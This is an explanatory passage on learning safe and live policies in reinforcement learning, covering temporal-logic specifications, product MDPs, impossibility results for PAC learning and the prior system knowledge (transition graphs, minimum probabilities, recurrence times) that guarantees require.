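# Learning safe and live policies from known system properties in reinforcement learning

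## Safety, liveness and the learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns how to act from the results of its actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Over many steps the agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward.

Some tasks have requirements that are hard to express as a sum of rewards. A delivery robot must never drive into a pit, which is a safety requirement, and it must keep making deliveries, which is a liveness requirement. Both requirements apply forever, and no finite amount of trial and error can guarantee them in an arbitrary unknown system. Every method with a guarantee therefore relies on prior knowledge of the system, such as which transitions are possible or the smallest probability among them.

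### Agents, policies and returns

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy chooses an action, possibly at random, based on the current state or the history so far. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a random process that produces an infinite run of states, and we can ask how likely the run is to have a given property.

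The agent's usual aim is to maximise the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, discounting with γ below 1 keeps the infinite sum finite, provided the rewards are bounded, and favours early rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read γ as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. For tasks that go on indefinitely, a common alternative is the mean payoff, the long-run average reward per step, which gives no preference to early steps.

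If the designer knows the transition probabilities and rewards of a small MDP, dynamic programming computes the best policy without any trials. Learning is needed when the probabilities are unknown. A model-based method estimates them from observed transitions and then computes a policy on the estimated model. A model-free method learns the policy directly or learns a value for each action in each state. Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, learns these values. Model-free methods often waste data, which matters when each trial happens on a real machine.

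Whatever the method, the agent must explore by sometimes trying actions that look worse than the best one so far, because its estimates may be wrong. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, the agent takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε. Every action, including any that leads to disaster, therefore has a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions.

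### Defining safety and liveness

The terms "safety" and "liveness" entered computer science through the study of programs in which several processes run at once. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) described a safety property as one which states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property as one which states that "something must happen". In one of his safety examples, a producer process never puts a message into a shared buffer when the buffer is full, and a consumer process never takes one out when the buffer is empty. His example of liveness is that a program terminates if its input is correct.

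Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned this into mathematics. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs, namely the runs that have the property, and they define the two kinds through finite prefixes:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite prefix, whatever it contains, has at least one continuation that lies in P.

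The "bad thing" in a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of events. Its "good thing" need not happen at a single moment and can consist of infinitely many events, as when a process must keep making progress.

Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property, which may seem counterintuitive. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, classes "the drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, because the drone has definitely violated it if it hasn't arrived after 30 minutes. Without the deadline, "the drone eventually reaches the target" is a liveness property.

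Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, "A holds until B happens, and B does happen" forbids a failure of A before B, which is safety, and requires that B happen, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the set of runs whose every finite prefix can be continued into P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of all runs except those in S but outside P. A run is then in both S and L exactly when it is in P. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix can be continued into L. If some continuation of the prefix is in P, that continuation is also in L. If none is, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L. The only property that is both safety and liveness is the one that all runs satisfy.

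A runtime monitor can detect a safety violation when it occurs, but it can never detect a violation of a liveness requirement such as "the robot keeps returning to the goal", because however long the robot has been away, it might still return. A finite record without violations doesn't guarantee that either kind of requirement will always hold.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for requirements on infinite runs. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, statements such as "the robot is at the goal" that are true or false in a given state. A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of propositions true there, as in *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to follow such formulas. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators about time:

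- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step ("always").
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- φ U ψ: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step before it ("until").
- X φ: φ holds at the next step.

The operators can be nested. GF φ means that at every step φ holds now or will hold later, so φ holds infinitely often. FG φ means that from some step onwards φ always holds. Until (U) and next suffice as primitives. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Lennartson and Jia, 2020) derives F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as ¬F¬φ.

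### A robot, a corridor and a pit

A four-state example illustrates the difficulties. A robot moves between a dock d, a corridor c, a goal g and a pit x, starting at the dock.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| d | wait | d |
| d | go | c |
| c | fast | g with probability 0.9, x with probability 0.1 |
| c | slow | g with probability 0.5, d with probability 0.5 |
| g | return | d |
| x | none | x for ever |

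The pit is an absorbing state, one that leads only to itself. The specification G¬x ∧ GF g requires the agent never to enter the pit and to visit the goal infinitely often.

A policy that waits at the dock forever produces a single run, d d d …, which never touches the pit, so the policy is safe. However, the run never reaches the goal, so the policy fails the specification.

Under the policy that always goes and always chooses fast, each trip succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot completes nine trips on average before it falls. An observer of the first ten trips would see no accident with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. But the specification requires the robot to survive every trip. The chance of surviving n trips is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for n = 50 and tends to 0 as n grows, so the policy satisfies the specification with probability 0.

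If the robot always goes and always chooses slow, it never reaches the pit. Each attempt ends back at the dock with probability 0.5, and the robot then tries again. The probability of n failures in a row is 0.5ⁿ, which also tends to 0, so from any point in the run the robot eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. This holds after every visit to the goal, and countably many events of probability 1 occur together with probability 1, so this policy satisfies the whole specification with probability 1.

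The run d c d c d c …, in which every slow attempt fails, is still possible in the sense that each of its steps has positive probability, and it violates GF g. The slow policy therefore gives almost-sure satisfaction, where the satisfying runs have total probability 1, but not sure satisfaction, where every possible run satisfies the specification. No policy for this robot achieves sure satisfaction. If a policy ever chooses fast, some possible run ends in the pit, and if it never does, some possible run never reaches the goal. Sure satisfaction must hold even if an opponent picks the outcomes, whereas almost-sure satisfaction relies on the outcomes following the given probabilities at every step.

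The robot example also shows how knowledge of a system changes what a finite observation can establish. Alpern and Schneider's definition covers all sequences of states, including those the robot's world cannot produce. Under that definition, GF g is a pure liveness property, so no finite observation can refute it. But x is absorbing, so a robot in the pit will never reach the goal again. Anyone who knows this can conclude that GF g is false as soon as the robot falls. In this system, GF g therefore implies G¬x.

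### Automata and the product MDP

Standard learning algorithms look for a policy on states, while an LTL formula is true or false of a whole run. This difference doesn't matter for the dock robot, because the right action depends only on where the robot is. It would matter if the robot had to avoid the pit and reach the goal exactly twice. The right action at the dock would then depend on the number of visits so far, which the state d does not record. A policy that sees only the current state satisfies this new requirement with probability 0. If it never goes, the robot makes no visits. If it goes with any positive probability, a robot that stays out of the pit will reach the goal infinitely often with probability 1.

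The solution is to add the missing part of the history to the state. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run in order and updates its state after each one. For the two-visit task, it needs states 0, 1 and 2 for the count and a trap state for a third visit or a fall. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run takes it through a marked state infinitely often; here the marked state is 2. Büchi automata can check exactly the omega-regular properties, which include every property expressible in LTL. The original specification, G¬x ∧ GF g, needs only three automaton states: a marked state entered whenever the label is g, an ordinary state entered at d or c, and a trap entered at x. The automaton can't leave the trap, so the Büchi condition enforces both safety and liveness.

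The product MDP runs the system and the automaton in step. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a system state and an automaton state. Write δ for the automaton's transition function. In Lennartson and Jia's definition, action a moves the pair (s, q) to (s′, q′) with

P⊗((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

In the two-visit task the dock now appears as (d, 0), (d, 1) and (d, 2). A policy that goes from the first two, waits at the third and always takes the corridor slowly satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and needs no memory beyond the product state. *Do It for HER* (2026) explains that, in general, transitions and rewards in the product are Markovian because the automaton state captures the necessary information about the history. The requirement on runs can therefore be expressed in terms of product states, and *Accelerated Learning with Linear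 Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) states the resulting problem as maximising the probability of reaching accepting product states infinitely often.

None of this requires knowing the transition probabilities. The automaton comes from the designer's formula, so only the system part of the product is unknown. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) points out that it is enough to update the automaton state with the labels observed at each step, so the full product does not have to be built. Model-free methods can therefore use the construction as easily as model-based ones.

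No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises FG p ("from some step onwards, p always holds"), because it would have to detect that step when it occurs. Lennartson and Jia restrict themselves to formulas that do have deterministic automata, arguing that these cover most cases of practical interest. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata are a more general solution. They confine nondeterminism to a few jumps, each of which becomes an extra action for the agent in the product. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines such an action as changing the automaton state with probability 1 and leaving the system state unchanged.

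Lennartson and Jia tested the approach on a 12-state system with the specification GF p ∧ GF q ∧ G¬r, which is similar to the dock robot's. One action carried a 0.1 risk of entering a forbidden state. After 1,000 learning updates, the policy had settled on a detour that visited both required places on every lap and avoided the forbidden ones. This was a toy example, but the construction is still in use. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that most existing approaches to learning from LTL work in a product MDP, and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) starts from one.

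### Maximising reward under a specification

Satisfying the specification is seldom all that the designer wants. The robot should also save energy, say, or finish its trips quickly. The problem is then to maximise a separate reward among the policies that satisfy the specification, either with probability 1 or with some other required probability. (Constrained MDPs are a neighbouring formulation, with limits on expected costs in place of the formula.)

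Reward and specification can conflict sharply. Suppose the dock robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends waiting and 0 otherwise. Without the specification, the best policy is to wait forever, for a mean payoff of 1. With it, the robot can wait K steps after each visit to the goal and then make slow attempts until it reaches the goal again. An attempt takes two steps, the robot needs two attempts on average, and the return takes one more step, so the mean payoff is K/(K + 5). That is 0.9 for K = 45 and 0.99 for K = 495. No finite-memory policy both achieves a mean payoff of 1 and visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1, but a robot that waits a little longer after every visit does both, because its average reward tends to 1. Liveness without a deadline therefore reduces average reward very little, since the robot can delay its visits for longer and longer. A designer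 who finds these delays unacceptable needs a deadline, which makes the requirement a safety property.

*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) studies this problem for a learner that knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities, but must learn the actual probabilities and the rewards. In one example, action b may give a higher reward than action a, but the learner must keep returning to a to satisfy the specification. The learner tries both actions many times and estimates their rewards. If b looks better, it plays b for K steps, then a once, and repeats. An unlucky sample can make it favour the wrong action, so its reward is near-optimal only with high probability. The specification is satisfied almost surely, whatever the estimates are.

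Another of their examples requires sure satisfaction, so the learner must be more cautious. It plays the tempting action in longer and longer episodes, and switches permanently to the reliable action the first time an episode passes without the required visit.

Safety alone is easier because one can first remove every action that might lead to a bad state and then run an ordinary learner on what remains, which is the idea behind shields. For the dock robot, this means removing the action "fast" in the corridor. Every remaining policy is safe, including the one that never leaves the dock. Liveness cannot be enforced before learning in this way, because no single action violates it.

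### Safety during training

A specification can apply only to the finished policy, or to everything the agent does from its first step. The second is much harder to meet. Suppose the dock robot learns by ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1 and has already learned that slow is better in the corridor. It still picks fast on 5% of its visits there, which makes the risk of a fall 0.5% per visit. Over 1,000 visits, the probability of at least one fall is above 99%, even though the learned policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 when exploration is switched off.

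In a simulator, a fall only produces data, and the program returns the robot to the dock. On a real machine, a fall may end the experiment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that safety is "not merely another reward term" because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and may be unacceptable during training. Discounting worsens the mismatch between reward and specification. At γ = 0.99, the return multiplies a penalty for a fall at step 1,000 by about 0.00004, while the specification counts the same fall as complete failure.

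Even a careful agent faces this problem. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when the dynamics are uncertain, so are the consequences of any action, which makes every interaction in some sense exploratory. Its method keeps a set of plausible models of the environment and looks for policies that satisfy the constraints even under the worst of them. The approach therefore depends on the set excluding enough possibilities before the agent acts.

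The standard theory of model-free learning, however, guarantees that Q-learning converges to the right values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For the dock robot, those actions include fast, and the chance of surviving n tries of fast is 0.9ⁿ. In a single run without resets, the robot cannot meet this condition, because if it keeps trying fast it will eventually fall into the pit and be unable to try anything else. To stay out of the pit from the start, the robot needs a reason to avoid fast before it has tried it.

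## What must be known about a system before learning can be guaranteed

Suppose someone carries the dock robot back to the dock after each fall, so that falls do no harm and only its final policy matters. Even then, no algorithm can guarantee a good final policy for every possible system. Such a guarantee requires some fact about the system that no finite number of samples can supply.

### The non-learnability theorem

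The guarantee here is PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". The designer picks two small numbers, ε and δ. After N samples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. N can depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, which the designer knows in advance, but not on the transition probabilities, because they are unknown before learning starts.

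*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that an LTL formula has a learner with this guarantee if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps either both satisfy it or both violate it. "The robot reaches the goal within 30 steps" is finitary, but "the robot eventually reaches the goal" is not. Neither is "the robot never enters the pit", since a run that has been safe for a million steps can still fail at the next one. Some classic reinforcement learning exercises are also not finitary when written in LTL. For example, balancing a pole on a cart becomes G up, which means that the pole always stays up.

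A requirement can have a deadline and still not be finitary. "The robot never goes more than 50 steps without visiting the goal" is a safety property because of its deadline, but no fixed number of steps H is enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. To get a finitary requirement, the designer has to end the whole task at a fixed step. Yang and colleagues show that a learner then exists. They turn the formula into a reward over finitely many steps and apply a known PAC algorithm for such rewards.

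### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two small systems. Each has a start state g and two absorbing states, h and q. In g the agent can take action a₁ or a₂, and either action leaves g with probability p and otherwise stays there. In the first system a₁ leads to h and a₂ leads to q, and in the second these destinations are swapped. The requirement is F h, "eventually reach h". An agent that always takes the action that leads to h satisfies it with probability 1, and one that always takes the other action satisfies it with probability 0.

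Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two systems sum to 1. The agent leaves g with probability p at every step whatever it does, so it eventually leaves, and the action it takes at that moment leads to h in exactly one of the two systems. Therefore, if ε is below ½, no policy can be within ε of optimal in both.

Now consider a learner that has never seen an exit from g. Its samples have the same distribution in both systems, so it has no basis for choosing between a₁ and a₂, and in at least one of the systems it succeeds with probability at most ½. The probability that N tries produce no exit is at least (1 − p)^N. The learner therefore fails in one of the systems with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ, which gives

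N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 2,302 samples for p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million for p = 10⁻⁶. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no N is large enough for every p. If p is 10⁻⁸, a learner that takes a million samples has a 99% chance of seeing no exit, and it then does no better than a coin toss. The argument also applies to algorithms that can sample any state and action they choose.

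The same pair is a counterexample for the safety requirement G¬q, "never reach q". Every run leaves g with probability 1, so avoiding q forever has the same probability as reaching h. The pair is also a counterexample for the liveness requirement GF goal if g and h are labelled as goal states and q is not. A run that ends in h is then in a goal state at every step, while a run that ends in q never returns to one.

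Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a pattern that satisfies it if repeated forever, but after any number of repetitions, a different ending can still violate the formula. Or the pattern violates the formula if repeated forever, and a different ending can still satisfy it. They build g from this pattern so that one of the two absorbing regions continues it and the other breaks it off. However many repetitions the agent has seen, it still doesn't know which action will end the pattern.

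Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result at the same time in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the agent must stay in its start state forever. One of its two actions always keeps it there and the other has a small probability of moving it out, but the agent doesn't know which is which. They conclude that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications as a class. This is weaker than the other theorem, which rules out each non-finitary formula individually and so identifies exactly which formulas are PAC-learnable. But Alur and colleagues also explain that better estimates don't solve the problem because safety is not robust. Even if a model's probabilities are off by an arbitrarily small amount, the best policy for that model can satisfy the specification with probability 0 in the true system.

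In 2021 Yang and colleagues also tested 15 algorithms on the three-state pair, combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods. They lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, raised N from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often each algorithm came within 0.1 of optimal. For each p, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as N grew, but the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate increased steeply as p fell. They found the same pattern in a small gridworld. The theorem doesn't depend on these experiments, but they illustrate its practical consequence, which is that a user who doesn't know p can't tell whether a policy has stopped changing because it is good or because the informative event hasn't happened yet.

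### Why discounted reward escapes

PAC algorithms for discounted reward have existed for decades, and they need no knowledge of the transition probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general reason by proving that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective assigns a number to every infinite run, and it is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other.

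Discounted reward meets the condition because, if each reward lies between 0 and 1, rewards after step H contribute at most γ^H/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and rewards after step 459 add less than 1. An LTL formula assigns each run either 1 or 0, so two values that differ by less than 1 must be equal. An LTL formula is therefore uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary.

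Discounting makes the problem learnable by reducing how much return a wrong action loses, and the three-state pair shows the drawback. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in h, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.000001. Always taking the right action earns an expected return of about 0.0099, and always taking the wrong one earns 0. On a scale that goes up to 100, both policies are near-optimal, so a learner with a PAC guarantee for discounted reward may return either. Yet the first policy satisfies F h with probability 1, and the second with probability 0.

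Yang and colleagues used their result to show that three objectives, which earlier papers had proposed as substitutes for LTL or for plain rewards, are PAC-learnable. A designer can also choose a finitary requirement, or accept a best-effort method that reports how good its policy is without guaranteeing a particular accuracy. The remaining option is to keep the infinite requirement and use knowledge of the system.

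### The transition graph

The transition graph records which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. For the dock robot, it shows that "fast" can lead to the goal or the pit, and "slow" to the goal or the dock.

In a finite MDP, the graph alone determines whether a policy with finite memory satisfies an omega-regular property with probability 1. Under such a policy, the run eventually enters, with probability 1, a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. Such a set is called a bottom strongly connected component (BSCC). Whether a set is a BSCC depends only on which transitions have non-zero probability. The policy satisfies a Büchi condition with probability 1 if every BSCC the run can reach contains a marked state.

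If the slow action succeeds with probability 0.01 instead of 0.5, the robot has to try more often, but it still reaches the goal infinitely often with probability 1. If the fast action leads to the pit with probability 0.000001 instead of 0.1, a policy that always chooses fast still satisfies the specification with probability 0. Anyone with the graph can therefore find the right policy for this robot without running any trials.

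In infinite systems, unlike in finite ones, the graph alone does not always determine whether a state is visited infinitely often with probability 1. Suppose a walker on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … moves up or down by one at random and turns back at 0. If it moves up with probability 0.5, it returns to 0 infinitely often with probability 1, but if it moves up with probability 0.6, it eventually drifts away for good, even though the graph is the same.

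*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) used this separation of graph and probabilities in an early PAC algorithm for LTL. The algorithm searches the product MDP for accepting end components. An end component is a set of states, with a choice of actions, that the agent can stay inside forever while every state remains reachable from every other. It is accepting if staying there satisfies the specification. For the dock robot, {d, c, g} with the actions go, slow and return is one such component. The graph determines these components, so the algorithm only has to maximise the probability of reaching one, which depends on the transition probabilities.

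Knowing the graph is not enough for this second part. In a modified version of the three-state pair, each action can lead to both h and q. In the first system, a₁ leads to h with probability 0.9p and to q with probability 0.1p, and a₂ does the reverse. In the second system, the actions swap roles. Both systems have the same graph, so a learner that has seen no exit cannot determine which action is right. The right action eventually reaches h with probability 0.9, and the wrong one with probability 0.1. Fu and Topcu therefore also require a bound T on the number of steps the optimal policy needs to nearly reach its eventual success probability. In the modified pair, this number is proportional to 1/p, so bounding it rules out very small values of p. They suggest that a learner can also start with T = 1 and keep raising it, but it then cannot determine whether T is large enough yet.

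### The minimum transition probability

The minimum transition probability, p_min, is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition in the system. A lower bound on p_min is enough, so the designer doesn't need to know which transitions exist.

This one number turns "we have never seen it" into evidence. If a transition has probability at least p_min, then n tries of the action miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. For p_min = 0.001, a learner that wants to see such a transition at least once with 95% confidence needs n ≥ log(0.05)/log(0.999), which is 2,995 tries. If the transition hasn't appeared by then, the learner can conclude with that confidence that it doesn't exist. (The lower bound of 2,302 in the theorem is smaller because a learner that has seen nothing can still guess, and guesses right half the time.)

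To learn a whole graph, the learner must correctly rule out all the missing transitions at once. The dock robot has four states and six pairs of a state and an available action, so there are at most 24 transitions to check. If p_min is 0.1 and the learner allows an error probability of 0.05/24 for each transition, it needs to try each pair 59 times, or 354 tries in all. It then has the right graph with probability at least 95%.

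Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, study how to estimate the highest achievable probability of reaching a target when one can only sample the system. Many earlier statistical methods gave only a lower bound, so they could not rule out a policy much better than the one they found. Brázdil and colleagues also compute an upper bound, and the learner can stop when the two are close. However, the upper bound may never come down in end components, which are regions where the agent can circulate indefinitely. They therefore treat a region as an end component once the agent has stayed in it long enough, and determining how long is enough requires something like p_min.

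Their work extends the 2014 conference paper *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* and corrects errors in it. They also rebuilt the algorithm's proof after finding problems in an older Q-learning paper that their sampling method relied on.

Such a guarantee can be useless in practice if it requires an astronomical number of samples. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, remark that previous approaches needed running times "longer than the age of universe" for systems with a handful of states. Their algorithm works with a bound on p_min alone or with the graph, and often gave reasonably precise results within minutes. It takes a time budget and returns a policy and the accuracy ε it can guarantee. Yang and colleagues point out that ε can be 1, which gives the user no information.

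### The ε-recurrence time

Knowing p_min bounds how long a learner must wait for a single transition, but learning an infinite requirement depends on how long a run must be before it shows what it will do forever. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) measures this length with the ε-recurrence time. For a fixed policy, this is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T from the initial state visits every state of some BSCC twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such T over all policies that choose one fixed action in each state. Kearns and Singh (2002) used a similar "mixing time" for the same reason in their work on average reward.

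After T steps, the loop the run is in is very probably the one it will stay in. Perez and colleagues prove that their algorithm ω-PAC, given T but not the graph, learns a near-optimal policy from a number of samples polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. In the original three-state pair with p = 0.001, the agent needs 2,995 steps to leave g with 95% probability, so the recurrence time T at ε = 0.05 is about 3,000. A designer who can guarantee a T of that size has ruled out the very small values of p that the impossibility proof depends on.

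A designer who knows only p_min and the number of states |S| can use an upper bound:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

The derivation assumes the worst case throughout. Suppose the run must visit all |S| states and can do so only along one path, on which every transition has probability p_min. An attempt then succeeds with probability p_min^|S| and takes |S| steps. After k = log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|) attempts, at least one has succeeded with probability 1 − ε/2. Two batches of k attempts give two visits with probability at least 1 − ε and take 2k|S| steps.

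The dock robot has |S| = 4 and p_min = 0.1. For ε = 0.05, log(0.025)/log(1 − 0.0001) is about 36,900, and multiplying by 8 gives a bound of about 295,000 steps.

The true recurrence time is 87 steps, so the bound is too high by a factor of about 3,400. A robot that always waits shows its final behaviour at once. One that always goes slowly must reach the goal twice, which it does within eight attempts with 96% probability, so 17 steps are enough. A robot that always goes fast takes the longest, because its final behaviour is to lie in the pit. It falls in within 29 trips with 95% probability, and each trip takes three steps, which gives the 87 steps.

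The gap is even wider in the gridworld that Perez and colleagues used for an experiment. The product has 12 states and a recurrence time of 19, while the formula with p_min = 0.2 gives about 22 billion.

The sample bound for ω-PAC grows with the cube of T, so using the loose estimate of 295,000 instead of 87 multiplies the bound by about 40 billion. Perez and colleagues' formula therefore shows that p_min is sufficient in principle, but a designer who wants to finish learning needs a better estimate of T from another source.

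Irrelevant rare events also don't affect the recurrence time. Suppose the dock robot, on leaving the dock, has a one-in-a-billion chance of landing directly at the goal. This shortcut lowers p_min to 10⁻⁹ and makes the bound useless, but it doesn't change which states the robot can stay among, and the recurrence time remains 87.

### A simulator that can start anywhere

Some algorithms assume a generative model, a simulator that the learner can start in any state with any action. A simulator provides access to the system rather than knowledge of its properties, and it doesn't restore a guarantee by itself, because the impossibility theorem holds even when the learner has one. Voloshin and colleagues proposed a PAC method for LTL in 2022 that uses such a simulator. According to *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025), the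 method also needs a known p_min.

A simulator, or generative model, lets the learner sample from any state without first having to reach it. For example, an agent may have to pass through a row of 20 doors, each of which opens with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends it back to the start. No single transition is rare, but an attempt reaches the last room with a probability of about one in a million. A learner that must begin every run at the start therefore needs about a million attempts for each visit to that room. With a generative model, it can begin in that room, so 2,995 tries there take 2,995 samples. The term p_min^|S| in the bound on the recurrence time accounts for long sequences of uncertain transitions like this one.

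Majumdar and colleagues point out that a physical robot can't begin in an arbitrary state, and their method does without the generative model. The only knowledge it still needs from those that earlier methods required is a lower bound on p_min. It also needs the ability to return to one fixed initial state. One algorithm first learns the graph, which is used to reduce the LTL problem to a reach-avoid problem, where the agent must reach a goal set without first entering a bad set. A second algorithm then learns to solve the reach-avoid problem. The guarantee is about regret, the sum over all training episodes of the gap between the best satisfaction probability and that of the policy in use. They prove that the average regret per episode tends to 0, and they give bounds that hold after finitely many episodes.

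### Safety-relevant dynamics and assumptions about the environment

All of these methods use accidents as data. If the dock robot tests the fast action 59 times, it will fall into the pit about six times on average. Avoiding these falls requires knowing about the danger in advance.

Guaranteeing safety can require little knowledge of the system. To keep the dock robot safe, the designer only needs to know that the action *fast* can lead to the pit and that no other action can. The designer doesn't need to know the probabilities, the rewards or the rest of the graph. Once *fast* is removed, the robot stays safe no matter how wrong its other beliefs are.

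Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without even this much knowledge. Their agents learn which actions are unsafe from the violations they commit, without a model or a human-provided safety specification. Violations fell significantly in the two domains they tested, one of them a cooperative cooking game. However, the agents must commit some violations to learn from them, and there is no proof that the neural network's predictions about safety are correct. Melcer and colleagues also assume that every state offers at least one safe action. This excludes systems with momentum, such as a car, which can be too close to a wall to brake in time.

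Designers can also state what they know as a formula. For the dock robot, one might assume GF slow → GF g, which means that if the robot chooses slow infinitely often, it reaches the goal infinitely often. The robot must then satisfy the specification on every run that satisfies the assumption. The policy that always goes and always chooses slow meets this requirement on every possible run, so the guarantee does not involve probability. The assumption excludes the one problematic case, in which every slow attempt fails. Such assumptions suit environments that contain people or other programs, whose behaviour may not follow fixed probabilities. For example, a designer may be confident that a door will always open again without knowing how often.

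### Where the knowledge comes from, and what happens when it is wrong

The graph is often the easiest thing to know, because physics and design restrict what can happen. In an example by Fu and Topcu, a robot that heads north on rough ground ends up in the cell to the north or in one of the two cells beside that one. The terrain changes the probabilities, but the list of possible cells is the same everywhere. Brázdil and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume full knowledge of the system, including the probabilities, for formally defined protocols, but much less reasonable for real-world systems with complicated dynamics.

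A programmer can read p_min from the code of software that draws its own random numbers, but for a machine it has to come from something like the failure rates of its components. If a fault occurs with probability 10⁻⁷ per step, a learner needs about 30 million tries of the same action in the same state to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The learner's own data cannot establish p_min, because a million tries without a fault are compatible with a fault that occurs once in ten million tries. The recurrence time has the same problem.

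The consequences of a wrong assumption depend on the direction of the error.

| Assumption | Error that costs time or reward | Error that voids the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on p_min | Too low | Too high |
| Bound on the recurrence time | Too high | Too low |
| Graph, for a safety requirement | Lists an impossible transition into the pit | Omits a possible transition into the pit |
| Graph, for a liveness requirement | Omits a possible transition to the goal | Lists an impossible transition to the goal |
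| Formula about the environment | Weaker than the truth | Stronger than the truth |

Dangerous errors in the assumed system properties produce no warning. Suppose a designer sets p_min to 0.01 when the rarest transition has probability 0.001. The learner stops after trying the action 299 times and reports with 95% confidence that it has seen every outcome, but the probability that it has missed the rare one is 74%.

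A designer who is unsure of p_min or the recurrence time can choose a cautious value and use more samples. With a graph there may be no cautious choice, because the specification usually combines safety and liveness. Adding doubtful transitions to guard against the pit may also add a route to the goal that doesn't exist. The designer can avoid this by keeping one list of transitions that might be possible, to use for safety, and another of transitions that certainly are, to use for progress.

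Observation can correct only some of these errors. If the graph omits the transition from the corridor to the pit, the robot discovers the mistake only by falling in. If the graph lists a route to the goal that doesn't exist, no single observation can expose the error, and the robot may keep trying the route forever. With a reliable p_min, it could give up after a known number of failures. An assumption such as "the door will always open again" provides no such limit, because the door could still open however long it has stayed shut.

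## Computing policies by dynamic programming on a model

Dynamic programming computes the best policy for a fully known model. Model-based methods for unknown systems use the same computation but must also allow for errors in their estimates.

### The lowest achievable risk

Let β(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a bad state from state s. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute it from a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state in terms of the values of its successors:

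- β(s) = 1 if s is a bad state
- β(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) β(s′) otherwise

For the dock robot, the only bad state is the pit x, and the equations are:

- β(x) = 1
- β(d) = min{β(d), β(c)}, for wait and go
- β(c) = min{0.9 β(g) + 0.1 β(x), 0.5 β(g) + 0.5 β(d)}, for fast and slow
- β(g) = β(d)

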